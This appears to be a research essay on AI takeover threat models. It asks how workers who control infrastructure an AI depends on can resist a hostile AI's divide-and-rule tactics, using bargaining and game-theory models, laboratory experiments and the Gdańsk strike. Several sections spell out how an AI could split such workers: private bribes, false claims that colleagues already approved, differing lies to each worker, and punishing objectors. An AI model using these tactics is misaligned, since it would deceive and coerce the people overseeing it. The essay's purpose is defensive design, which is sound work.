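# Designing human chokepoints that an AI cannot divide and rule

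## Why an AI might depend on workers, and why that protects no one unless they can act together

A human chokepoint is a task that a system needs done and that only a small, identifiable group of people can perform. AI systems run on chips, electricity and cooling, and people still make, supply and repair most of what these require. An AI that came to pursue harmful aims would therefore still need some of those people to work. They could stop it if they noticed that something was wrong and refused together. Such an AI would have a reason to divide and rule, which means keeping people from acting together by treating, informing or threatening them separately. Designing human chokepoints means arranging these jobs, and the contact between the people who hold them, so that divide and rule fails.

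### A control room as an example

The last usable reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania closed in 2019. Its owner, Constellation Energy, renamed it the Crane Clean Energy Center and plans to restart it in 2027. It should produce 835 megawatts, with Microsoft as the main customer on a 20-year contract, according to Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers*. PhillyVoice reported in *Three Mile Island to be restarted earlier than expected* (2025) that the plant had about 400 full-time employees in June 2025 and was 64% staffed. Full staffing would therefore be roughly 625 people.

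Very few of those 625 may run the reactor. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules for existing plants, *§ 50.54 Conditions of licenses*, only a licensed operator or senior operator may handle the controls. Whenever the reactor operates, a licensed person must be at the controls and a senior operator must also be in the control room. Reviewers also look for enough licensed staff to fill five rotating shifts, according to the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026). If each shift has four licensed people, five shifts make twenty. Those twenty are chokepoint workers, a term that covers everyone who holds such a post, including reliefs and trained reserves.

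Nobody could replace the licensed operators overnight. Under the licence conditions reproduced by FindLaw, a licence is valid for only one facility, and an operator who has been off shift too long must work 40 hours under supervision before resuming. The holder also cannot assign the licence to someone else, according to *§ 55.53 Conditions of licenses* in the eCFR, a continuously updated online version of US federal regulations. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), which deals with chips and export controls, attributes a chokepoint's power to switching costs, qualification periods, inventories and the time it takes to build new capacity. These factors apply to labour too. For example, a site with a month of spare parts can wait out a refusal that would stop a site with none.

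Still, the crew at Crane has less leverage than its small size suggests. The plant will feed a regional grid, so a data centre that buys its output can usually draw on other plants when Crane stops. A refusal there would work only if other crews refused too, or if the grid had nothing to spare. The plant also needs licensed operators partly because the law requires them. An AI that could work the controls through software would need them only while someone enforced that law.

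The legal minimum crew can also change. The NRC set its minimum in 1983, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Under newer rules for new plants, an applicant may propose its own minimum, which the NRC reviews against the plant's design and the operators' workload. The eCFR text still keeps unlicensed people off the controls at those plants, but a more automated reactor may need fewer licensed operators.

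The need for manual work is harder to remove by changing the law. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* points out that data centres cannot be wired or cooled without electricians, pipefitters, welders and other trades. The few people who know one site's switchgear might count as a chokepoint, but a whole trade is far too large.

### Dependent and self-sufficient AI

A dependent AI directs work but still needs human labour to maintain its hardware, power and supplies. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, expects that in the early 2030s AI systems will be better than the best people at any remote computer task. Such systems could then use human physical labour to build robots, according to *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’*.

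Self-sufficient AI could maintain and expand itself with no human labour. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposed it as a more concrete milestone than "artificial general intelligence". The test is whether AI systems could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would need robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings just to stay switched on. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power sources.

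An AI would need more than skill to pass the test. If people still maintained the power plants on the day they all died, an AI that knew how to do the job might fail to get robots into place before the grid went down. Cotra also expects an ambiguous period in which robots do a great deal and nobody can say how irreplaceable the last few workers are. She doesn't treat dependence as a guarantee of safety, because she thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep control while people still performed key physical tasks.

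People disagree sharply about how long AI will depend on humans. Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, debated the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2026. Cotra thought AI would more likely than not become self-sufficient within 10 years. Lee put the chance of that happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

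Lee's doubts are mostly about robots' bodies. Robot hands lack the touch and precision of human ones, and a robot is uneconomical if its elbow motor wears out after a week. He also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. If every semiconductor worker vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra thinks robots lack good minds more than good bodies, and that companies will train AI on the unwritten knowledge because doing so is profitable. Production figures do not settle the disagreement. Output of humanoid robots doubles about every six months, but from tiny numbers, and Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* notes that most of them cannot yet do much useful work.

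The debate also covered a milestone short of full self-sufficiency that is more relevant to chokepoints. Cotra asked when a thousand people doing unskilled physical labour, wearing head cameras and directed by the AI through earpieces, could sustain an AI population. Lee agreed that something like this could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he thought it would take tens of millions of people because the remaining jobs are scattered. If the AI needs ore from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. He also said he hoped people wouldn't put up with it.

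Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people, and she wants someone to count them and track the number. She is concerned about what happens as it falls. Her exchange with Lee suggests that once it reaches thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors could make the difference in a takeover.

The earpiece also makes workers easier to replace. A reactor operator knows things that a stranger does not, whereas almost anyone with working hands could replace someone who only has to follow spoken instructions. The AI needs human labour just as much in both cases, but the person with the earpiece has very little to bargain with.

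### Why being needed is not enough

Leverage is the ability to withhold something the other side needs and cannot get elsewhere. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, used a bargaining model to show how heavily leverage depends on the other side having no alternative source.

In the model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Each side has a *disagreement point*, which is what it ends up with if they fail to agree, and a *no-interaction baseline*, which is what it would have without the other. For people, the baseline is life before AI. If the two sides fail to agree, the AI can fight people or just outbid them for land and energy, which pushes their disagreement point below their baseline. People may then rationally accept a deal that leaves them worse off than if the AI had never existed.

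The AI's *independence*, written θ, is the fraction of its output that it could still produce without human help. At θ = 0 it depends on people completely, and at θ = 1 it does not need them at all. Losing human help costs the AI a fraction 1 − θ of its output, so an AI that cares nothing for people will give up at most that fraction of the resources to keep it. When the AI has nothing to fear from a conflict, a deal can leave both sides above their baselines only if

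θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h),

where x_h is the share people need to be as well off as before AI, and x̄ is the share that keeps human labour and infrastructure going. The AI's capability does not appear. Greater capability raises what the AI gets from cooperation and what it gets alone in the same proportion.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee a good deal, because the split also depends on *bargaining power*, Mohseni's term for advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit. In one illustrative scenario, the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power all grow, with x_h at one third and x̄ at 0.05. A mutually good deal stays possible until independence reaches two thirds, but the deal people actually get drops below their baseline at an independence of about 0.34.

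So far humanity has bargained as one party. Mohseni then lets the AI buy what it needs from any of several identical groups. Each group names a price and the AI takes the lowest. If the winner gets more than its disagreement point, which is what it would have with no deal, a losing group could have done better by asking for slightly less and winning the work. The only stable price therefore leaves every group at its disagreement point, however much the AI needs the input. Groups that differ only in their disagreement points fare little better, since the winner gets at most the second-lowest one. A coalition that jointly controls the input avoids this result because no other group can undercut it.

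In this invented example, two crews can each run the cooling plant of a large data centre, and the AI needs only one of them. The AI produces 110 units a day with a crew at work and 10 without. Each crew lived on 30 units a day before the AI arrived and would now have 20 without a deal. Crew A asks for 60, Crew B offers to do the job for 50, and Crew A comes back with 40. They keep undercutting each other until they reach 20, where neither gains by going lower. If the same work brought the AI 1,100 units a day instead of 110, the crew it hired would still get 20.

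Suppose instead that the crews bargain as one and pool what they get. One works while the other keeps its fallback of 20. With no deal, the crews have 40 between them and the AI has 10. A deal adds 80 to the combined total, and splitting that gain evenly gives each side 40 more.

| Arrangement | AI pays | Crew A ends with | Crew B ends with | AI keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
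| Crews compete | 20 | 20 | 20 | 90 |
| Crews act jointly, even split of the gain | 60 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Crews act jointly, AI takes nine tenths of the gain | 28 | 24 | 24 | 82 |
| Crew B breaks the pact and works for 50 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 60 |

Even if the crews act jointly, they may not get back to the 30 each had before the AI. If the AI is the much stronger bargainer, each crew ends with 24, which is still better than having no deal. The pact is also fragile because the AI can make a private offer, which is a reward, threat or message given to one worker or crew and hidden from the rest. If the AI privately offers B the job for 50, B and the AI each end up 10 better off than under the even split, and A bears the loss.

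Chokepoint workers would often hold out for something other than pay. For example, crew A might demand that an outside engineer inspect a suspicious shipment before anyone installs it. If crew B will install it without the inspection, crew A loses its place by refusing, and the shipment is installed anyway.

One reply from economics is that even if AI does everything better than people, comparative advantage may leave work that is worth paying them for. Mohseni grants that people would then add something, but they collect its value only if the AI cannot get the same thing from other people. Competition among buyers is more promising, because several AIs bidding for the same workers would push pay up, to as much as the full value of the work. But copies of one model, or AIs run by one developer, may bid as a single party.

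Leverage belongs to whoever holds the chokepoint, and those people may use it only for themselves. Twenty reactor operators, for example, could stay united and accept a raise without protecting anyone else. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, an elite of 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. Even if the AI has no goodwill, the elite stays above its baseline until the AI's independence passes 0.92. At an independence of 0.5, everyone else already needs the AI to care a good deal about people to stay above theirs. That gap comes from assuming that everyone else bargains from a weaker position, but the worry doesn't depend on the exact figures.

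### Replacing the people who might refuse

Crew A's rival could also be a machine. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group of people might use AI to seize power. It points out that even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and that people in all of these roles have sometimes resisted unlawful or immoral orders. AI staff loyal to one leader would remove the need to win anyone over. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose their force once AI workers could replace the strikers, and the new ruler could then replace even loyal supporters.

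The argument assumes AI well beyond today's, able to surpass top experts and to control robots that do the work of soldiers and labourers, but it does not assume that machines have replaced everyone. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. An AI would likewise need to replace only the people whose refusal could stop it. Forethought describes human plotters, but the mechanism works the same way whether a person or an AI gives the orders.

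Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* without assuming that anyone is plotting. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they rely on human labour and thought, and that unions lose leverage once employers can use AI instead of workers. They also expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that machines look likely to take over. At a chokepoint, that would leave fewer trained reserve workers before machines could do the job, and so fewer people for an AI to win over.

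For now, AI's demand for power is renewing the need for some skilled workers. The United States is trying to revive three closed nuclear plants, partly to power data centres. In ABC News' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026), the engineer Todd Allen explains that the plants' owners have to bring back nuclear workers and make sure their training is current. Those workers will have leverage as long as they can act together and substitutes are scarce.

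### Four safeguards, and where the evidence comes from

Four safeguards are meant to help workers act together. An independent channel lets them communicate in a way that the AI cannot read, cut off or imitate. Rotation moves people between posts and crews so that the AI does not have months to influence the same isolated person. A shared plan record lets all chokepoint workers see one another's instructions and what those instructions are for. An outside reporting path takes a worker's warning to people who can act on it, with no step run by the AI.

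Nobody has tried such a design against a capable and hostile AI, so the evidence is indirect. Game theory shows when it makes sense for a worker who is unsure of the others to hold out, but under simplified assumptions like those in the two-crew example above. Laboratory experiments put volunteers in small versions of the same dilemma, with low stakes. Strikes and mutinies had real stakes, but the opponent was human and usually had trouble watching everyone at once. Infrastructure operators have long experience with shift handovers, two-person rules and incident reporting, which they built to deal with mistakes, fatigue and occasional sabotage.

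## How separate treatment breaks a group, worked through as a game

Mohseni's bargaining model explains why crews that compete for one job drive down their own price. Workers who don't want to undercut each other can still fail to act together, because each must decide without knowing what the others will do. Game theorists have studied this problem mostly through rulers and their subjects. An AI that directs a few dozen operators is in much the same position as a ruler, except that it can watch and message all of them at once.

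### A ruler and two groups

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) described policing a ruler as a coordination problem among citizens, made harder by their differing positions. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) assigned numerical payoffs to a version of Weingast's game so that volunteers could play it for money.

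The ruler moves first and can leave groups A and B alone, take from both, or take from one and share some of the proceeds with the other. Each group then acquiesces or challenges, without seeing the other's choice. A challenge lowers the challenger's payoff by 1 whether or not it works, and it works only if both groups challenge. Each cell below gives the payoffs to the ruler, A and B, in that order.

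| Ruler's move | Both acquiesce | Only A challenges | Only B challenges | Both challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves both alone | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Takes from both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Takes from A, shares with B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |

Suppose the ruler takes from both. If B acquiesces, A gets 2 by acquiescing and 1 by challenging, so A acquiesces too. If B challenges, A gets 7 by challenging and 2 by acquiescing, so A challenges. Submission and joint resistance are therefore both stable, because neither group gains by changing its choice alone. Both groups would much rather have 7 than 2, but that preference alone doesn't move them from submission to joint resistance.

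Now suppose the ruler takes 6 from A. Half is wasted, the ruler keeps 2 and B receives 1. B gets 9 by staying quiet and 7 by joining a successful resistance, so a B that cares only about its own payoff never joins, and A has no reason to challenge alone. By giving B 1, the ruler avoids a loss of 8. If the game is played only once, joint resistance is no longer stable.

Weingast solved this by repeating the game. Suppose that if either group stays quiet about a transgression, cooperation ends for good and the ruler takes from both groups in every later round. If B challenges the ruler on A's behalf, B gets 7 now and 8 in each later round. If B stays quiet, it gets 9 now and 2 in each later round. Challenging therefore loses B 2 now but gains it 6 in each later round, which is worthwhile as long as B values the next round at least a quarter as much as the present one. Joint resistance is then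 stable again, and the threat of it keeps the ruler from ever transgressing.

The ruler can use repetition too, as Cason and Mui point out. If B challenges on A's behalf, the ruler can make B the next victim and offer A the share. B then has to worry that A will take it. Similarly, a chokepoint worker who stands up for a colleague on Monday could find on Tuesday that they are getting the bad shifts and disciplinary letters instead.

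### Knowing, and knowing that the others know

Suppose the ruler takes from both A and B, and let q be the probability A assigns to B challenging. Challenging is worth 7q + 1(1 − q) to A and acquiescing is worth 2, so A does better by challenging if q is above one in six. That threshold seems low, but B is making the same calculation about A, and each knows it. If A suspects that B expects A to acquiesce, then A should expect B to acquiesce too.

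A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose two operators each notice an unexplained order to disable an alarm. Both know that the order is wrong, but neither knows whether the other noticed. If the first operator sends a note, the second learns that both of them noticed, but the first can't tell whether the note arrived. If the second replies, the first learns that it did, but now the second can't tell whether the reply arrived. If they talk face to face, each can see that the other has heard, so neither is left with this doubt.

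The two operators can have common knowledge that the order is wrong and still not know what to do, because submission remains stable even when both dislike it. They also need to expect the same response from each other. They can get that expectation from an agreed trigger, which is an event defined in advance that requires them to stop and check with each other. If the crew has already agreed that nobody disables an alarm without phoning the other control room, each operator has a reason to expect the other to stop.

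### Buying workers one at a time

Private offers can split a group even when nobody in it starts out favoured. Suppose three workers vote on a plan with an approval threshold of two, meaning two of them must agree before a critical action goes ahead. If the plan succeeds, each worker loses 10, including anyone who voted against it.

The payment a worker will accept for her approval depends on what she believes the other two have done. If she knows that exactly one of them has approved, her approval decides the outcome, and she should refuse anything under 10. If both have approved, she will lose 10 whatever she does, so she is better off accepting even 1. The AI therefore tells each worker privately that the other two have already approved, and all three approve for 1 each. The AI pays 3 in total and causes 30 in losses, leaving each worker 9 worse off than if all of them had refused.

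The lie works only while the workers can't compare notes, but an AI with enough money doesn't need to lie. Suppose it makes its offers openly and truthfully, one worker at a time, and everyone knows it would pay up to 25 for the approval. If worker A refused, the AI would pay B and C a little over 10 each, the plan would go ahead, and A would lose 10 without being paid anything. So A signs for 1. B sees that if he refused too, C could still approve the plan and would do so for a little over 10, so B also signs for 1. The AI gets the two approvals it needs at a total cost of 2.

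This is so cheap because each worker is certain that the next one will sell. If the three could credibly promise each other to refuse, A's refusal would no longer be pointless. Bargaining together, they would want at least 30, their total loss. A threshold of three would also help, because a worker who hears that both others have agreed would know that the outcome depends on her, and the AI would have to pay each worker 10.

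An AI that didn't want to depend on anyone's beliefs could openly offer two of the workers slightly more than 10 and the third nothing. Those two would accept no matter what they expected the others to do, and the third would bear the loss alone. The economists Ilya Segal and Eyal Winter worked on contracts of this general kind. Che, Huang and Lim (2026), in *First They Came for the Others*, describe that literature as discriminatory contracting, in which the party making the offers treats people differently to overcome their coordination or to guarantee the result it wants. The AI here gains by treating the three workers differently even though they are identical.

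The same thing happens in markets, where economists call it naked exclusion. A monopolist signs so many buyers to exclusive contracts that a rival can't find enough customers to enter the market, so the buyers who didn't sign have to buy from the monopolist too. Claudia Landeo and Kathryn Spier ran this game as a laboratory experiment, with participants playing the firms and the buyers. The game closely resembles the three-worker plan because most of the harm from a buyer's decision to sign falls on others.

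A private promise has one weakness, which is that the person who receives it has little reason to trust it. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) models leaders who are tempted to deny costly debts to past supporters. A leader whom nobody can hold to account finds it hard to recruit, because each supporter expects to be cheated once the fight is over. A leader does better with a council where supporters can judge together how he has treated any one of them. A worker who takes a secret bribe from an AI has no council or witness, and should discount the AI's promise accordingly. But the AI can avoid this problem by paying in advance, so workers shouldn't rely on distrust of its promises to prevent bribery.

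### Why a bystander may stay out

In Che and colleagues' model, the attacker offers no bribe. It attacks one target first, and the second has to work out whether she is next. They deliberately removed the coordination problem described above by letting the bystander see the attack, and whether the first target fights back, before she decides whether to join the fight. If she knew she was next, she would join, and the first target, expecting her help, would fight. Any failure to resist therefore comes from doubt about what the attacker wants.

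A target who surrenders loses L. A target who fights loses d, plus L if the attacker wins. The attacker beats one target who fights alone with probability p1, and two who fight together with probability p2. Suppose L = 10, d = 3, p1 = 0.8 and p2 = 0.2. A target then loses 10 by surrendering, an average of 0.8 × 10 + 3 = 11 by fighting alone, and an average of 0.2 × 10 + 3 = 5 by fighting alongside the other. Each target would therefore rather surrender than fight alone, but would fight if sure that the other would too.

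For the bystander, joining costs 5. Staying out costs 10 multiplied by the chance that she is next. She stays out if that chance is at most

k = (p2 L + d) / L = 5/10 = 0.5.

Her estimate depends on what the first attack reveals. Let the attacker's gain from each target be a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely and the two gains independent. Everyone knows which target the attacker values more, but only the attacker knows the amounts. Each attack costs c. If the attacker expects the first target to surrender, it attacks whenever the larger gain exceeds c, which has probability 1 − c². It will go on to the bystander if both gains exceed c, which has probability (1 − c)². Given that the first attack has happened, the chance that she is next is therefore

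(1 − c)² / (1 − c²) = (1 − c) / (1 + c).

At c = 0.1 the chance is 82%, and she joins. At c = 1/3 it is exactly 50%, and division becomes possible at this value and above. At c = 0.6 it is 25%.

A higher cost of attack can make the targets easier to divide. An attack that costs almost nothing may be the first of many, but when an attack is costly or breaks a strong norm, the bystander supposes that the attacker had a special reason to go after that particular person. With these numbers, joint resistance deters every attack when c is between 0.2 and 1/3. Just above 1/3, if the bystander stays out, the probability that the first target is attacked jumps from zero to 8/9, and the bystander's own risk jumps from zero to 4/9. Both fall again as c rises further.

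Joint resistance remains stable above 1/3, but division becomes stable too. The figure of 8/9 is based on the assumption that the targets settle on the outcome the attacker prefers. Che and colleagues also work out a case where the targets sometimes resist together and sometimes don't, and find the same upward jump at the same cost.

Suppose an AI has a turbine technician suspended for falsifying a maintenance log. The charge may be true. If the AI would face an inquiry for a false accusation, her colleagues may conclude that it wouldn't have taken the risk without good grounds, and not defend her. Inquiries and penalties still deter some attacks, but they also make the remaining ones look justified. Her colleagues could judge the case better if they knew that technicians at three other sites had lost their posts in the same month.

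In the model, the more closely the attacker's gains from the two targets are correlated, the more an attack on one reveals about the danger to the other, and the harder it is to keep them divided. Division is easier if the attacker has a publicly known reason to single out the first target or honestly announces a particular grievance against it. Evidence of a wider campaign can lead the bystander to help the first target. The attacker also benefits when the bystander believes the reassuring explanation because the alternative is frightening, or expects neutrality to earn some goodwill.

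Pledges can make matters better or worse. Suppose c is 0.2, so that without pledges the bystander would put her chance of being attacked next at two thirds and join the first target in resisting. The attacker now promises to leave her alone and to forfeit 0.2 if it breaks its word, and she agrees to forfeit 0.2 if she helps the other target. Her chance of being next drops to three eighths. She stays out, because she expects to lose 3.75 that way and 5.2 by joining. The threat of joint resistance had deterred all attacks, but now the first target is attacked with probability 0.96 and the bystander with probability 0.36. The promise therefore makes her less safe, even though the attacker would lose 0.2 by breaking it.

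A pledge between the targets has the opposite effect. At c = 0.6, the bystander loses 2.5 on average by staying out and 5 by joining. If she would also lose more than 2.5 by abandoning the other target, joining becomes the better choice. She doesn't have to believe that she is in danger, and nobody has to win an argument about the AI's intentions at the time. In general, the penalty must exceed L(k − φ), where φ is her estimate of the chance that she is next. For workers, the penalty could be a union fine or their coworkers' contempt, but it must be something the AI can't secretly compensate them for.

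Who the pledge covers also matters. Che and colleagues add a third target who may later defend the second. The more reliable that help is, the less reason the second target has to defend the first. At a power plant, a union that defends permanent staff could make them more willing to stand by while an outside contractor loses a job. A pledge among the permanent staff alone would leave the contractors as the obvious first targets.

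In the model, the bystander always sees the first attack. This assumption favors the workers, because an AI that manages people through separate screens might hide the attack from her.

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) applies a similar idea to people whose jobs AI is taking now and those whose jobs it may take later. In its model, the conflict is a series of battles in which each side's strength is split among its parts. Against a single opponent with twice the group's total strength, a united group wins with probability 1/3, while a group split into three parts wins with probability about 1/6. Uniting requires a sacrifice up front, so members do it only if they think it will improve their chances enough and if they care enough about the future. An opponent can therefore keep a group apart by persuading its members that resistance is futile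 or that the threat is far off. The battle model is highly simplified, and division matters less against a weak opponent.

### What happened when people played the game

Cason and Mui ran the ruler game with students at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia. Their data cover 522 people, including 144 from an earlier study. The instructions used neutral words, so "Person 1" chose an "earnings square" and "Persons 2 and 3" chose X or Y. In some sessions the two responders could send each other one private message after the ruler's move, saying which choice they intended to make. The messages weren't binding, and the ruler knew about them but couldn't read them.

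The table gives average rates after the first 20 rounds, when people had learned the game. By then, nearly all transgressions involved taking from one responder and sharing with the other.

| Who plays together | Ruler transgresses, no messages | Ruler transgresses, with messages | Joint resistance, no messages | Joint resistance, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners every round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
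| Same group for 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |
| Same group for 8 rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Same group for a random time, 8 rounds on average | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |

A single non-binding signal reduced transgression under every arrangement. If the favoured responders had cared only about money, the signal should have made no difference in the one-off game, because they gained from the transgression. Evidently, some people will give up a bribe to stop an unfair ruler, provided they think the other person will act too. Sessions varied widely around the averages, though. In one 50-round session with messages, responders jointly resisted 89% of the time, and in another they never did.

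The most important message came from the person who had been offered the share. When only the victim signalled an intention to resist, joint resistance followed less than 4% of the time. When both did, it followed 48 to 70% of the time, depending on the arrangement. Messages also made it less common for one responder to challenge alone and pay for nothing. A channel that carries only complaints from the worker under pressure would therefore miss most of the benefit, so the colleagues whom the AI has treated well need to use it too.

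Rulers did retaliate. Nine of the eight-round games without messages that ended in persistent transgression began with the favoured responder resisting alone, and in eight of those nine the ruler made that person the next victim. Cason and Mui then ran sessions that shuffled the responders' labels every round, so the ruler couldn't tell who had challenged. Joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%, and resistance by the favoured responder rose from 12.8% to 30.2%. Hiding identities had about as much effect as allowing messages did in the other treatments. People would find it much harder to hide from an AI that draws up the roster and reads the door logs.

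*Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (Cason and Mui, 2007) found that letting responders send each other messages raised the share of rounds without any transgression from 7% to between 25% and 37%, depending on whether they talked before or after the ruler moved. When rulers could see the messages, responders wrote different ones, and rulers used what they read to choose whom to target. If workers wrongly believe that a staff chat hosted by the AI is private, using it could leave them worse off than not talking at all.

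In Cason and Mui (2015), *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*, successful joint resistance rose from 15% when players could send only a one-word signal to 58% when they could write freely. In Cason and Mui (2015), *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, replacing each player with a small group made no difference to the rates of resistance or transgression, which is some reassurance that the findings aren't limited to people deciding alone.

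The responders were students who knew the payoffs exactly and were playing for roughly 25 to 60 dollars, whereas a chokepoint worker might be risking a career on a suspicion. The rulers were also students, and they couldn't forge a message from one responder to the other or talk to each of them for months beforehand. The direction of the effects is probably more trustworthy than their size, but even the direction depends on the ruler being unable to use the responders' channel.

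### Private and public messages

An AI could also divide workers by telling them different things about the plan itself. Private messages can leave it considerably better off than a public announcement. They never leave it worse off, as long as it controls what each person hears, because it can always send everyone the same message.

Suppose a change to a plant is harmless with probability 1/4, and two of three workers must sign before it can go ahead. Each worker signs if she thinks the change is at least as likely to be harmless as harmful. The workers can't inspect the change, but they know how often the AI's reports are misleading.

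With a public report, the AI announces "safe" for every harmless change and for one third of the harmful ones. Harmless changes make up 1/4 of the total, and one third of the harmful 3/4 is also 1/4, so a change reported as "safe" is equally likely to be harmless or harmful. Everyone signs, and one third of the harmful changes go through. If the AI lied any more often, a "safe" change would more likely be harmful than harmless, and nobody would sign.

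With private reports, the AI handles harmless changes in the same way. For half of the harmful ones, it picks two workers at random, tells them "safe", and tells the third "unsafe". For the other half, it tells everyone "unsafe". Each worker hears a false "safe" in one third of the harmful cases, the same as under the public report, so she still signs. But half of the harmful changes now go through, because the AI no longer lies to a third worker whose signature it doesn't need.

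Comparing reports defeats this particular scheme. Whenever the scheme lets a harmful change through, one of the three workers has an "unsafe" report, and no harmless change produces one. If the workers always compare reports, the AI can do no better than it would with a public report, and the share of harmful changes that pass falls from one half back to one third.

Talking doesn't reduce it to zero, because in the remaining cases all three have heard the same false report and learn nothing new by discussing it. To catch those cases, somebody has to bring in information that didn't come from the AI, such as a gauge reading taken by hand or the opinion of an engineer from another company.

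Talk can also fail because the listener has no reason to believe it. The ruler game always has an equilibrium in which responders ignore each other's messages, so nobody has a reason to send honest ones. A worker who privately gains from the plan may promise to refuse and then sign. The laboratory results suggest that people often do better than this, but the subjects were strangers with little to gain by lying, and an AI could make that gain much larger.

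Giving each worker better information separately isn't a reliable fix either. *It's Not Always the Leader's Fault* (Kyriazis and Lou, 2023) models a leader who knows the true situation and acts first, and followers who each have their own noisy reading of it. Acting is more rewarding when others act too. When the followers' readings are imprecise enough, they all copy the leader, and everyone gets the best outcome. When the readings are precise, each follower relies more on his own and worries about what the others have seen. Coordination can then fail even if everyone knows which action would be best for the group.

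The leader in that model wants what the followers want, and the followers don't talk, so the model has little direct bearing on a hostile AI. If a hostile AI led, the followers' readiness to copy it would itself be the danger. But operators who each had an excellent private instrument, and couldn't see anyone else's, would worry just as much about what the others had seen. They would do better if they all saw the same readings and each knew that the others saw them too.

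### Matching safeguards to the ways of dividing a group

The safeguards below counter the moves described above. Several moves require more than one safeguard, because a channel for comparing notes doesn't much help workers who haven't agreed what to do next.

| Lever of division | Why it works | Safeguard that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Telling each worker that the others have agreed | Nobody thinks her own refusal matters | An independent channel for checking before anyone signs, and an approval threshold high enough that each signature counts |
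| Buying approvals openly, one at a time | Each worker expects the next one to sell | A joint promise to refuse, made before any offer arrives |
| Favouring one worker at another's expense | The favoured worker gains by staying quiet | A pledge of mutual defence with a real cost for breaking it, and a channel that favoured workers use too |
| Making the first attack look like a special case | Bystanders think they are not next | A shared plan record and reports from other sites, so that a pattern is visible |
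| Promising one worker that she is safe | Her estimated risk falls and helping others costs her more | An agreed trigger: any private promise of safety goes to the whole crew |
| Punishing whoever objects first | Others learn to keep quiet | Objections that don't reveal who made them, and an outside reporting path |
| Working on the same isolated person for months | She has nobody to compare her treatment with | Rotation between posts and crews, on a roster the AI doesn't write |
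| Sending different reports to different workers | Each report is believable by itself | A shared plan record that all workers can see, and know the others can see |
| Sending everyone the same false report | Comparing notes turns up nothing | Inspection by people and instruments outside the AI's control, through the outside reporting path |

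## What let subordinates hold together in the past

Strikes and mutinies show how people behave when refusal is dangerous and the other side is trying hard to separate them. British sailors who refused orders in 1797 could be hanged, while the volunteers in Cason and Mui's experiments stood to lose a few dozen dollars. Each case below covers whom the ruler could not do without, how he tried to split them, what kept them together, and how it ended.

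### Gdańsk, August 1980

In July 1980 Poland's communist government raised the price of meat, and strikes broke out around the country. Managers settled them one factory at a time with local pay rises.

In early August the managers of the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk dismissed Anna Walentynowicz, a crane operator and free trade union activist, a few months before she was due to retire. On 14 August the yard's workers stopped work and demanded her job back. Lech Wałęsa, an electrician whom the yard had sacked four years earlier, climbed in to join them and became their leader.

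Few of the yard's roughly 16,000 workers were hard to replace individually. They had leverage because they occupied the site. In December 1970 protesters on the coast had marched into the streets, and soldiers had shot dozens of them. This time the strikers stayed inside the gates, so the state couldn't bring in replacements without a battle.

The authorities cut the yard's telephone lines but missed the one in the clinic. Alina Pienkowska, the yard's nurse, used it to call Jacek Kuroń, a dissident in Warsaw, who passed the news to Western journalists. Foreign radio stations then broadcast it back into Poland. The authorities later cut the lines between Gdańsk and the rest of the country.

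On 16 August the director offered the shipyard a separate settlement, with a pay rise and Walentynowicz's job back. The strike committee accepted and Wałęsa declared the strike over. By then workers at other enterprises in the city had struck in support, and the deal gave them nothing. Henryka Krzywonos, a tram driver, told the meeting that the smaller workplaces would be crushed if the shipyard abandoned them. Wałęsa changed his mind, but thousands of workers were already walking out, and the management controlled the loudspeakers. Pienkowska, Walentynowicz and a few others ran to the gates to argue with people as they left. Only a small minority stayed that night.

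The separate offer had nearly worked. It failed because people it would hurt were in the room when the committee accepted it and could object within minutes. If the director had made the same offer to Wałęsa by private message, Krzywonos might have learned of it from the radio.

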